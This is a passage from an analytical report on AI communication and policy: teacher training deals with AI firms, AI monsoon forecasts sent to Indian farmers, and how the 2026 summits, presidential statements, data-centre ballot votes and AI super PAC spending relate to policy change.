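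Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, replied that nobody else was helping. The union also cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education in its email to members on the day of the launch. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. The union's behaviour is better evidence than her statement, because she negotiated the deal and is hardly a neutral judge of it.

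On the same day in May, the union called for a ban on AI tutors and other AI for students in elementary schools, a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16, and a tax on large technology companies. The companies' money has not silenced the union, but it could influence the academy in less obvious ways. A course on building AI agents is based on the assumption that teachers should use them, and may not cover whether a school needs them at all. In its plan, the union also asks the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, which comes close to accepting the critics' main point.

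The union has also used the relationship to get concessions. In September 2026 Microsoft signed a 30-page agreement on privacy and oversight in schools, and from November 1 it offered the same protections to every US school district, according to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*. Microsoft's promises include not training AI models on student or teacher data, except for narrow safety and security purposes. Anthropic signed a binding agreement on November 9, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *AFT, UFT and Anthropic Sign Binding AI Safety and Privacy Agreement* (2026).

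World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the union for signing the first of these agreements with a company that funds its academy. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a child-advocacy group, told Common Dreams that the deal puts an unfair burden on schools and that legislators should have set enforceable standards for the whole industry. His criticism is more useful, because a contract protects only the schools that sign it. Weingarten, too, points to the lack of such standards, which she says made the agreement necessary.

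### Training, use and worry

Training on AI has spread quickly in American schools. *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) cites EdWeek Research Center surveys in which the share of teachers with no training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 42% by early 2026. By then, 22% had attended several sessions and 9% received ongoing training, which leaves about 27% with a single session.

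Teachers' use of AI rose sharply from 2024 to 2025. Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD, a non-profit that trains teachers, told Education Week (2026) that training lets teachers see "practical use cases" and gives them the confidence to try the tools. Training can't be the whole explanation, because *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that it continued to spread in 2026 while educators' use of AI held steady over the year to November.

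One possible reason is that the teachers who don't yet use AI are the reluctant ones. In the early 2026 survey, 13% were not at all eager to learn about using AI in their teaching and 24% were only slightly eager. Others may have learned what AI can do and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. That would be a good outcome of honest training, although anyone who measures success by use would count it as a failure.

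Many teachers worry less about their own use of AI than about their students'. In an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers in June 2026, 54% said AI makes it harder for students to develop critical thinking, 57% said it hinders their ability to assess what students know, and 59% said it damages trust between them and their students, according to K-12 Dive. The margin of error for a sample that size is at least four points, so the 54% may not reflect a majority of teachers. Teachers can think AI harms students and still want to teach them about it. About three in four thought schools should teach responsible use of AI, according to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026).

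*What Teachers Want From Generative AI Professional Learning* (Nucci, 2026) summarises interviews with more than 60 educators. They wanted to try AI on their own lessons and student data, with colleagues who teach the same subject, over a whole school year. They also wanted AI to help with work they were already doing, such as returning feedback faster or writing goals for students. One said that a training session unconnected to that work feels like "one more thing". They became confident by getting a poor answer from a tool, changing the instructions and trying again, not by watching somebody else demonstrate it.

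Nucci's summary is the best evidence here that teachers prefer specific uses. But the interviews covered what teachers liked, and teachers can enjoy a course that doesn't improve their lessons. Nucci also works for WestEd, which sells the kind of training recommended in the summary.

Nucci's recommendation that school leaders link AI to innovation and not to cheating needs more care than the others. Teachers felt freer to experiment when leaders did this. That may help a teacher who is afraid to try a chatbot, but it doesn't help one who has thirty essays to mark and can't tell who wrote them. In the NPR/Ipsos poll, 55% of teachers said students use AI mostly as a shortcut. These teachers will think a principal who talks only about innovation is out of touch with the classroom.

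Clear rules might help more than a better slogan. In an October 2025 survey reported by Education Week, only 13% of educators said their district had an AI policy and had made it clear to both teachers and students.

### What they asked and what they heard

Teachers have come closest to getting an answer on privacy. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in Queens, told Sparks that teachers have a duty to protect students' data and asked of AI, "do the AI abide by that, too?" The contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic at least partly answer her question because a school can enforce them, unlike a general promise of responsible AI. Weingarten told Education Week that anything less than legally enforceable provisions is "simply a wish list".

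Doctors want to know who is liable when AI contributes to a mistake. Even a well-informed speaker can't fully answer this, because courts and legislatures have to decide. But the speaker can say that the matter is unsettled, which is more useful to a doctor than another estimate of how many hours the software saves.

When teachers ask how AI affects students' thinking, AI companies have mostly turned the question back to them. When OpenAI joined the academy, it called AI "a powerful ally" that could free up time for teaching, and cited a Gallup study in which teachers who used AI reported saving six hours a week. It also acknowledged that it is hard to help students think critically when answers are instantly available, then said that teachers must lead the conversation. Asking teachers to lead respects their expertise, but they can't learn from a conversation whether a year with a chatbot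 makes 12-year-olds worse at writing. Independent researchers could study that, and the companies have more money to pay them than any school does.

Teachers also want to know about their jobs. An English teacher quoted by Fortune asked, "Are we going to be replaced with AI?" In 2016 Hinton confidently answered that question for radiologists, and he was wrong. The academy's founders speak of putting teachers "in the driver's seat", which is kinder but doesn't answer the question. A speaker could instead say which parts of a teacher's work AI already does well, admit that nobody knows how soon it will do the rest, and add that school boards and legislators decide how many teachers to employ. That answer won't reassure everyone, but it could help a student decide whether to become a teacher.

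## Talking to farmers

A farmer who hears that the rains will be late has to decide within weeks how much land to plant, and researchers can measure the fields. Finding out whether a workshop on AI made someone a better teacher can take years. After a small randomised trial of monsoon forecasts in India, the government sent forecasts made partly with AI to about 38 million farmers in 2025, telling them when the monsoon would reach them.

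### One forecast, opposite decisions

In the southern Indian state of Telangana, about 55% of workers are in agriculture, mostly on small farms that depend on the summer monsoon. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, so farmers plant more land and more valuable crops when they expect one. If they are wrong, they can lose what they spent. Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others.

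Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), in *The value of forecasts*, tested whether a forecast would help farmers. In 2022 they randomly divided 250 villages into three groups: 497 households in 100 villages received a forecast, 248 households in 50 villages received insurance, and 495 households in 100 villages received neither. The forecast was that the monsoon would likely start between June 11 and 19, a dry spell would probably follow, and continuous rain would come after June 29, according to *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty.

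Every household in the forecast group heard the same prediction of an average year. Whether that was good or bad news depended on what the farmer had expected.

| The monsoon would come… | Land planted | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|
| later than the farmer expected | −22% | −$341 |
| when the farmer expected | no change | no change |
| earlier than the farmer expected | +21% | +$493 |

*Source: J-PAL. The profit figures are imprecise.*

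If the three kinds of farmer had been equally common, the average change in land would have been (−22 + 0 + 21) / 3, or about −0.3%. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast. The average in the nanotechnology experiment hid opposite reactions in the same way, but those reactions depended on people's values, while the farmers' depended on their earlier beliefs about the rain.

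The farmers who got bad news are the most relevant to the dispute about gloomy messages. They planted less, were 31% less likely to add a new crop, and seem to have turned to other work, with their non-farm business activity up by 42%. They could do this because the forecast came about 40 days before the rain, when they could still change their plans. As with the fear appeals that work best, people had an effective way to respond, and they didn't have to wait for a government to act. The trial didn't compare early warnings with late ones, so it can't prove that timing was decisive, but a warning that came after planting would have been too late for farmers to plant less.

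It is harder to show that bad news made these farmers better off. Their farm profits appear to have fallen, as one would expect when people plant less, but severe floods that year made profits hard to interpret. The trial found that households with the forecast ate food worth 7% more per person and scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on a welfare index, but these averages include farmers who got good news.

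The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute in Germany. J-PAL credits it to "recent advances in weather modeling" and doesn't mention AI. The trial is therefore evidence that farmers use a good forecast, whatever produced it. A speaker shouldn't cite it as proof that AI raised anyone's income.

### Building a forecast around the farmer

In 2024, the Indian agriculture ministry tested text messages on 9.45 million farmers, 850,000 of whom received the Potsdam Institute's forecast. For 2025, it wanted local forecasts updated weekly. A team led from the University of Chicago tested seven models against nearly 60 monsoon seasons, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth. The team chose Google's NeuralGCM, which combines atmospheric physics with a neural network, and the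 European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS, which learns from data alone.

Neither model was good enough by itself more than a week ahead. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, explain that a forecast has to beat what the farmer already knows, and a farmer looking at a dry field knows that the monsoon hasn't started. In one part of central India, historical records give a 9% chance that it starts in the week after June 26. But if it has not started by then, all the earlier dates are ruled out. Their figures imply that this happens in about 21.4% of years, so

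P(starts next week | not started yet) = 0.09 / 0.214 ≈ 0.42

A message that said 9% would have been worse than the farmer's own judgement. Aitken and colleagues therefore used 124 years of rain-gauge records to build this calculation into the forecast, and combined it with the two AI models. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* calls the result a "pioneering blend of AI models", but the rain-gauge records were just as necessary.

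Farmers influenced what the forecast predicted as well as its wording, though consulting them was a much smaller exercise than a public dialogue. A few wet days can tempt farmers to sow just before a dry spell that kills the seedlings, so the researchers counted the monsoon as having started only with the first five-day wet spell that had no ten-day dry spell in the following 30 days. After farmers in focus groups said that rain in April or May wasn't really the monsoon, the researchers also excluded any rain before the monsoon officially reached Kerala, in the far south.

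### Sending odds by text message

A forecaster can tell farmers what to do or tell them how likely something is. Aitken and colleagues favour probabilities because farmers with different resources should act differently on the same forecast. Suppose a farmer who sows now gains *G* if the rain continues and loses *L* if a dry spell follows, which has probability *p*. Sowing now pays on average if

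(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

A farmer who would gain $100 if sowing now succeeds and lose $100 if it fails should sow if the risk of failure is below 50%. One who would gain $100 but lose $400, perhaps by having to borrow for new seed, should wait unless the risk is below 20%. If the forecast risk is 30%, the first farmer should sow and the second should wait, so giving both the same instruction would be bad advice for one of them. Telling them the risk lets each choose well. A farmer who can't afford a bad year might want the risk to be even lower than these thresholds.

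*Scaling Insights* (2025), from PxD, the non-profit that designed the messages, reports that farmers in the 2024 pilot had asked for something simpler. They wanted precise dates, information about how accurate past forecasts had been, and short texts. Nobody can honestly name a precise date four weeks ahead, but people may handle odds better than their requests suggest. When PxD randomly gave coffee growers in Karnataka different kinds of rain forecast, they responded better to messages like "a 60% chance of 1 inch or more" than to a single figure, according to PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers*.

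The designers of the monsoon messages ran focus groups and A/B tests, in which different people get different versions. Farmers found percentages easier to understand next to a ratio out of 100, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). A message might say "30%, or 30 out of 100", for example. Anyone who quotes a probability of catastrophe to the public could do the same.

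Past accuracy is also easy to misstate. J-PAL reports that the Potsdam forecast had been right in each of the previous ten years, but when researchers tested it on the past fifty years, it was right in about 73% of them. If its true accuracy were 73%, ten correct years in a row would have a probability of about 4% (0.73¹⁰). The method may have suited recent years better, or the ten-year streak may have been luck. A farmer who hears only about those ten years could easily think the forecast is certain to be right.

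### When the rains stalled

In 2025 the monsoon reached Kerala on May 24, eight days early, and news reports led people to expect an early season everywhere. By May 29 it had stopped moving north and stayed put for more than two weeks. Both AI models had predicted the pause three to four weeks ahead, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). The Innovation Commission, based at the University of Chicago, says farmers received no other forecast of it. The ministry sent new forecasts every week until continuous rain arrived.

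Aitken and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between each probability and what happened (1 if the monsoon started in that period, 0 if not). Lower is better. A forecast that gives 60% to the right period and 10% to each of four others scores

(1 − 0.6)² + 4 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.20

while one that is completely certain of a wrong period scores 2. The 2025 forecasts scored about 20% better than historical averages, compared with 5–10% better over 2000–2024. That doesn't mean they were unusually accurate in 2025. They did about as well as in a typical year, while the historical averages did badly because the season was so strange.

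The messages came too late for some farmers. The forecasts covered 28 areas, each about 200 kilometres across, and in seven of them the monsoon had already started, by the researchers' definition, before any message went out. The ministry kept sending forecasts for an area until the weather service declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of it, and the weather service's definition didn't always give the same start date as the researchers'.

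Farmers reported using the messages. India's junior agriculture minister, Bhagirath Choudhary, said that 31% to 52% had adjusted their planting decisions, including when to sow and which crops to grow, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. These figures don't show how many would have changed their plans anyway after three dry weeks. In the 2024 pilot, 90% of 339 farmers said the forecasts helped them make better planting decisions, but only 39% said they used them to decide when to plant. Some farmers may have given favourable answers to be polite to the government call centre.

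A randomised comparison in the state of Odisha is more rigorous but narrower. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes surveys of 1,007 farmers in places where the forecast came by text message and a recorded phone call from the state, and 1,051 in places where it came only by text message. Because both groups received the forecast, the comparison measures the effect of adding a call, which matters to people who can't read, but not the effect of the forecast itself. Harigaya (2025) registered the trial, as *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*, on October 14, after a first round of surveys in August, so the registration is a weaker safeguard than one filed before data collection began.

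The economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the forecasts, says they probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spent. The programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, or roughly $1 million in total, so he is right if farmers gained more than $2.70 on average. If one farmer in five acted on the message, those farmers would have to gain more than $13.50 each on average. That is plausible, since four earlier trials of weather forecasts found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. But nobody measured the gain in 2025, and Kremer co-founded PxD and sits on its board.

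India's own agencies took a larger part in 2026. In May the government launched an AI monsoon forecasting system that covers 3,196 blocks (local administrative areas) in 15 states and one union territory. Every Wednesday it issues probabilistic forecasts for up to four weeks ahead. The minister who launched it said its error margin was around four days, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026).

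That year also showed how easily people can mistake such a margin for a guarantee. The weather service had forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by May 26, give or take four days. Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026) criticized the forecast because the monsoon was about five days late even with that allowance. This forecast was separate from the local ones, but a farmer who hears that "the government's forecast" was wrong may not distinguish between them. A margin is more useful if the message also includes how often the rain arrives outside it.

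### Advice from a chatbot

The monsoon forecasts answered one question that millions of farmers shared. An advisory chatbot is meant to answer whatever a farmer asks, such as why a tomato plant's leaves are turning yellow. One of the best known is FarmerChat, which the non-profit Digital Green developed with partners including Karya and Gooey.ai, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026). Another, Krishi Sathi, works in Hindi and English and can take spoken questions and reply aloud, which helps farmers who read little. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) explains that Krishi Sathi first asks follow-up questions to get the details it needs, then looks them up in a curated farming database and writes an answer from what it finds.

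Researchers can check a forecast against a rain gauge, but someone who knows farming has to mark a chatbot's answers one by one. Independent evaluators also need access to the chatbot. *AgroAskAI* (2025), which presents a competing system, reports that Farmer.Chat restricted independent evaluation by requiring users to upload their own content or join a registered team. A competitor has a reason to complain, but a ministry considering whether to recommend a chatbot should want it independently evaluated.

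Even a low error rate matters when people ask many questions. If a chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly, a farmer who asks 20 in a season will get one wrong answer on average. Some errors would be harmless, but a wrong pesticide dose could ruin a crop. Human advisers could catch some of these mistakes if the chatbot passes difficult questions to them.

The closest evidence on income comes from a simpler service in Odisha, which gives farming advice by phone. According to the Innovation Commission, a randomised trial found that it raised average profits per farmer by $4.50 to $13, and by $30 to $47 in areas hit by excess rain. The yearly cost fell from $0.76 per farmer to under $0.20 as the service grew from 1.4 million farmers to 5 million. A chatbot would have to do better than the phone service to justify any extra cost and risk of error.

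Farmers can also ignore good information. In a trial in Maharashtra published in 2012, a text service with weather forecasts, market prices and crop advice had no effect on what farmers did. The Innovation Commission suggests that they missed the forecasts because they received up to a hundred messages a month. The trial can't confirm that explanation, but the possibility is a good reason not to send daily tips along with monsoon warnings.

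### Data, cost and who gains

The 2025 forecasts were free, which makes economic sense. Farmers pass forecasts on to their neighbours, so a company would struggle to sell them. One farmer's use of a forecast doesn't leave less for others, so a fee would mostly reduce the number of people who benefit. A chatbot is easier to charge for because it answers each user separately and its provider can block anyone who hasn't paid.

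Free services still need farmers' data. The ministry could reach 38 million people because it already had their phone numbers, and it planned to share the 2026 forecasts partly through Agri Stack, a government platform for farm data. In 2021 dozens of Indian farmers' rights and digital rights groups objected to Agri Stack, partly because the ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft for a pilot before India had a data protection law. A weekly forecast requires little more than a phone number and a location, but a chatbot can also collect information about which crops a farmer grows and which have failed, and a lender or seed company might pay for that. Farmers should be told who can see this information before they ask their first question.

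PxD took its lists from a national scheme that supports landholding farmers, so its messages could easily miss tenants and labourers who own no land. They too can lose a season's work when the monsoon is late. Radio would reach more of them, but it can't broadcast a separate forecast for each village.

Even landholders may gain less from a national programme than from a trial. Aitken and colleagues assume that one farmer's decision doesn't affect another's income. This is reasonable for 100 villages, but if millions of farmers plant more of the same crop, its price falls. If forecasts raised the harvest by 5% and the price dropped by 10%, farmers' revenue would fall by 5.5% (1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945), while shoppers would pay less for food. Forecasts that mainly prevent wasted seed would carry less of this risk, because farmers save the money they would have spent on that seed whatever happens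 to crop prices.

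## From public messages to government policy

Companies and campaigners pay for messages about AI largely because they hope governments will respond. Between 2023 and 2026, governments changed their AI policies several times. The public argument about AI also shifted, sometimes within days of a policy change, but it is much harder to show that the argument changed the policy than that the two moved at similar times.

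### Why influence is hard to prove

On September 21, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Thirteen days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. But Abbott was also six weeks from an election against a Democrat who blamed him for the pace of construction and wanted a moratorium. The timing alone doesn't show whether Abbott acted out of fear of Coxon's warning or fear of voters, but the second explanation is far more plausible.

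Officials' own accounts are better evidence of what influenced them than dates are. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction in a speech a week before hosting the first AI summit. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before they and others published it, so we can't separate the public statement's effect from the private meeting's. Officials also like to tell good stories, which can exaggerate an influence. A White House aide told the Associated Press that President Biden had found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which he watched before signing an executive order on AI in 2023. That anecdote doesn't show that the film led to the order.

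Documents can be more revealing, for example if a bill copies a campaign group's wording or a minister's memo discusses its poll. Researchers can also compare places that differ in only one respect, such as whether residents saw an advertising campaign:

effect = (change in towns with the campaign) − (change in similar towns without it)

Suppose support for banning data centres rises from 60% to 70% in towns where the industry advertises and from 60% to 75% in similar towns where it doesn't. The advertisements lowered support by five points compared with what would have happened without them, but they would look like a failure to anyone who saw only the ten-point rise in the towns where they ran.

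Even a message that wins over the public may not change policy. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of proposed rules whose features varied at random. They chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, or about 56% of the time against 44%. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety, but the US government emphasised innovation. A 12-point gap gives politicians some reason to change course, though not an overwhelming one.

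### From safety to impact

The first international AI summit met in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. Later hosts changed the summit's title and agenda.

| Summit | Title | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the European Union recognised that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments backed an international scientific report, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models. |
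| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain refused. France and its partners launched a $400 million foundation for AI in the public interest. |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. |

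A summit in Seoul in May 2024 came between the first two of these. It added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside safety, and 16 companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model.

The new frame was most obvious in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the other governments. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order three weeks earlier, so Vance was explaining a policy the administration had already chosen, and his speech can't have caused it. Vance later read *AI 2027*, but we don't know whether it changed any decision.

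The hosts also wanted different things. France was trying to attract investment in data centres and AI companies, while India wanted AI to help with farming, health and education in poorer countries. If India had hosted the first summit, it might have been about impact from the start. The summits' titles are therefore weak evidence that governments stopped worrying about catastrophe. Some of what they set up at Bletchley Park also carried on, including the international scientific report on AI's risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, which had new editions shortly before both the Paris and Delhi summits. This gives people who want to warn the public a reason to ask for institutions while a government is listening, because institutions can continue after it stops.

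Britain allows a slightly better comparison because it is one country at two times. It announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By then Britain had a new governing party and the United States had a new president, so we still can't attribute the new name to a change in public argument.

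Britain was still interested in the risk of losing control of AI, though the institute's name alone would probably suggest otherwise. The institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. It did drop bias, which critics of extinction talk had wanted governments to put first. This can't be explained simply as talk of extinction crowding out present harms, because the government dropped bias just as extinction was getting less attention at summits.

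### Trump and the guardrails

In posts on September 14, 2026, President Trump called the risks of AI a hoax, a rare case of a head of government plainly reacting to warnings about AI. The posts came two days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development, and Trump was pushing back against Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also compared fears of AI to warnings about climate change, Agence France-Presse reported in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

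Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He took the executives' willingness to speak against their own interest as a sign that they were bad at business.

Trump sounded different within two months. On October 4 he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Less than a week after the November 3 midterm elections, he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", and seemed open to working with Democrats on them, according to the Reuters story *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His condition was that regulation must not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

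Trump's tone changed much more than his stated policy, which makes it harder to argue that he was slowly persuaded. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reports that on September 13, the day before the "hoax" posts, he played down the risks and rejected a slowdown but said that guardrails could be added. His November position was close to that one, and throughout the autumn he opposed slowing down, citing competition with China. An election defeat explains his change in tone at least as well as anything an AI researcher said.

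Trump's speeches were a poor guide to his administration's actions. In June, well before the September warnings, he issued his own order on AI, and the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful model. The ban, which the government later lifted, was one of the strongest interventions of the year.

### Forty votes against data centres

On November 3 voters in 10 states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40. It won in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it, Stanciuc reports.

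In most of these towns the voters made the policy themselves, which avoids part of the problem of proof. Their reasons are also fairly clear. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger about electricity bills, water and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. More general fears about AI may have contributed too. But in the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres had risen without any change in broader views of AI, and we would expect those views to have changed as well if warnings of extinction had been driving the opposition.

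In the towns that voted on data centres, 77% of voters rejected them, according to Mahoney. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of these towns already had organised opponents and might not have been typical. But an NBC News exit poll found a similar share of voters, 76%, would oppose a data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports big majorities against them.

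In the NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres at least a major factor in how they voted for Congress. By contrast, 1% named technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's surveys, and 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. Differences in the questions explain some of the gap. Gallup's respondents had to think of AI themselves, while NBC's poll named it, and a voter can have several major factors. Still, staff who told their bosses that the subject wouldn't matter in November gave them poor advice.

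It is less clear that anyone lost a seat in Congress because of AI. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published, or 87%, had records that strongly favoured AI. We can't interpret that figure without knowing how many of the winners had such records too. Suppose 200 House Republicans ran again and 150 of them had such records. Then 8.7% of those 150 lost (13), compared with 4% of the other 50 (2). If 173 had such records, the two rates would be practically the same. Newsweek also describes two of five defeated Republican senators as 60%, which should be 40%. The 60% is right only if it includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek counts separately because of the industry's donations.

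Party also complicates the comparison, because Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats. A swing against the president's party would have removed many supporters of data centres even if nobody had been thinking about AI. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But they also ran in a good year for Democrats.

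### What the votes mean for the four positions

People who warn of extinction expect public pressure to move governments, and in November it did, but the pressure was about the local effects of data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas, proposed a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. A company could comply with all of these laws and still train a dangerous model. Restrictions might still affect AI development considerably, because Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Voters worried about their bills may slow AI more than any warning has, unless companies build elsewhere.

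The votes support the idea that people respond to harms that affect them directly, which helps the case for putting present harms first. But critics such as Hanna and Bender had listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing, while voters acted on their electricity bills. The votes therefore don't show that experts know which harms people will respond to.

That detail supports the view that experts should listen first. Jamil Davis, an organiser for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that organisers have to hear about people's problems before asking them to vote, and that utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time". Black-led environmental groups had also spent years demanding a say in what gets built near their homes, including in their fight over Elon Musk's xAI facility in Memphis. A binding vote gives people more power than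 the participants in *GM Nation?* had.

A yes-or-no vote on a ban is a crude measure of public opinion, though, because voters can't choose a data centre with safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a local ban depended heavily on whether the alternative included safeguards. Some of these towns might have accepted a data centre that paid for its own power supply.

The votes count most against the idea that talking about AI's benefits wins people over. In August Build American AI, a non-profit tied to the industry's largest political network, announced a campaign for data centres in battleground states, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Towns in all three states later voted against data centres. We have no similar towns that saw no advertisements to compare them with, so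 we can't tell whether the campaign was ineffective or just too small. Data centres are also difficult to promote with a positive message, because the people who live beside them bear most of the burdens while the users are spread around the world. A speaker could make a much stronger positive case with Fei-Fei Li's example of software that detects when a hospital patient falls.

### What the money said about AI

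Political groups also spent heavily to promote opposing AI policies. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both work mainly through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for political advertising. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

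The donors have large interests in the outcome. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It also reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind the other network. Anthropic required that its money not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). That condition may have had less effect than it seems to, because a donation that covers a group's other work frees up other donors' money for advertisements.

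Many of the advertisements this money paid for didn't mention AI. In Utah, a group funded by Leading the Future praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, another group it funded praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai found that Public First's groups also changed their view of Trump to suit the audience. *'I got crushed'* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, quotes an advertisement for an Oregon Democrat about standing up to "big pharma". Advertisements like these can help elect friendly candidates to Congress, but they can't change what anyone thinks about AI.

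The main exception was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI companies disclose their safety measures and report incidents. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, 42% of everything they spent on primaries. Public First's side said Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be". Leading the Future's side pointed to an old donation linked to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

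Even the side that wanted lighter rules therefore spoke as if voters cared about AI safety and children, and it attacked Bores rather than his cause. Professional campaigners usually test their lines, so this choice is a clue to what they thought voters believed. It also fits the message tests in which messages about children did well. Neither of the quoted ads mentioned extinction. Bores lost, although his supporters outspent his opponents. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future could hardly claim that voters had rejected Bores's ideas.

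Its other results are also hard to interpret. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a group backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. But groups that want a good record tend to back candidates who are already ahead. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

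The networks grew more cautious as the general election approached. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

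Money can still influence policy in ways an election result doesn't capture. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill. Testing this would require interviewing legislators, or comparing how many AI bills members in safe and unsafe seats sponsored before and after the race.

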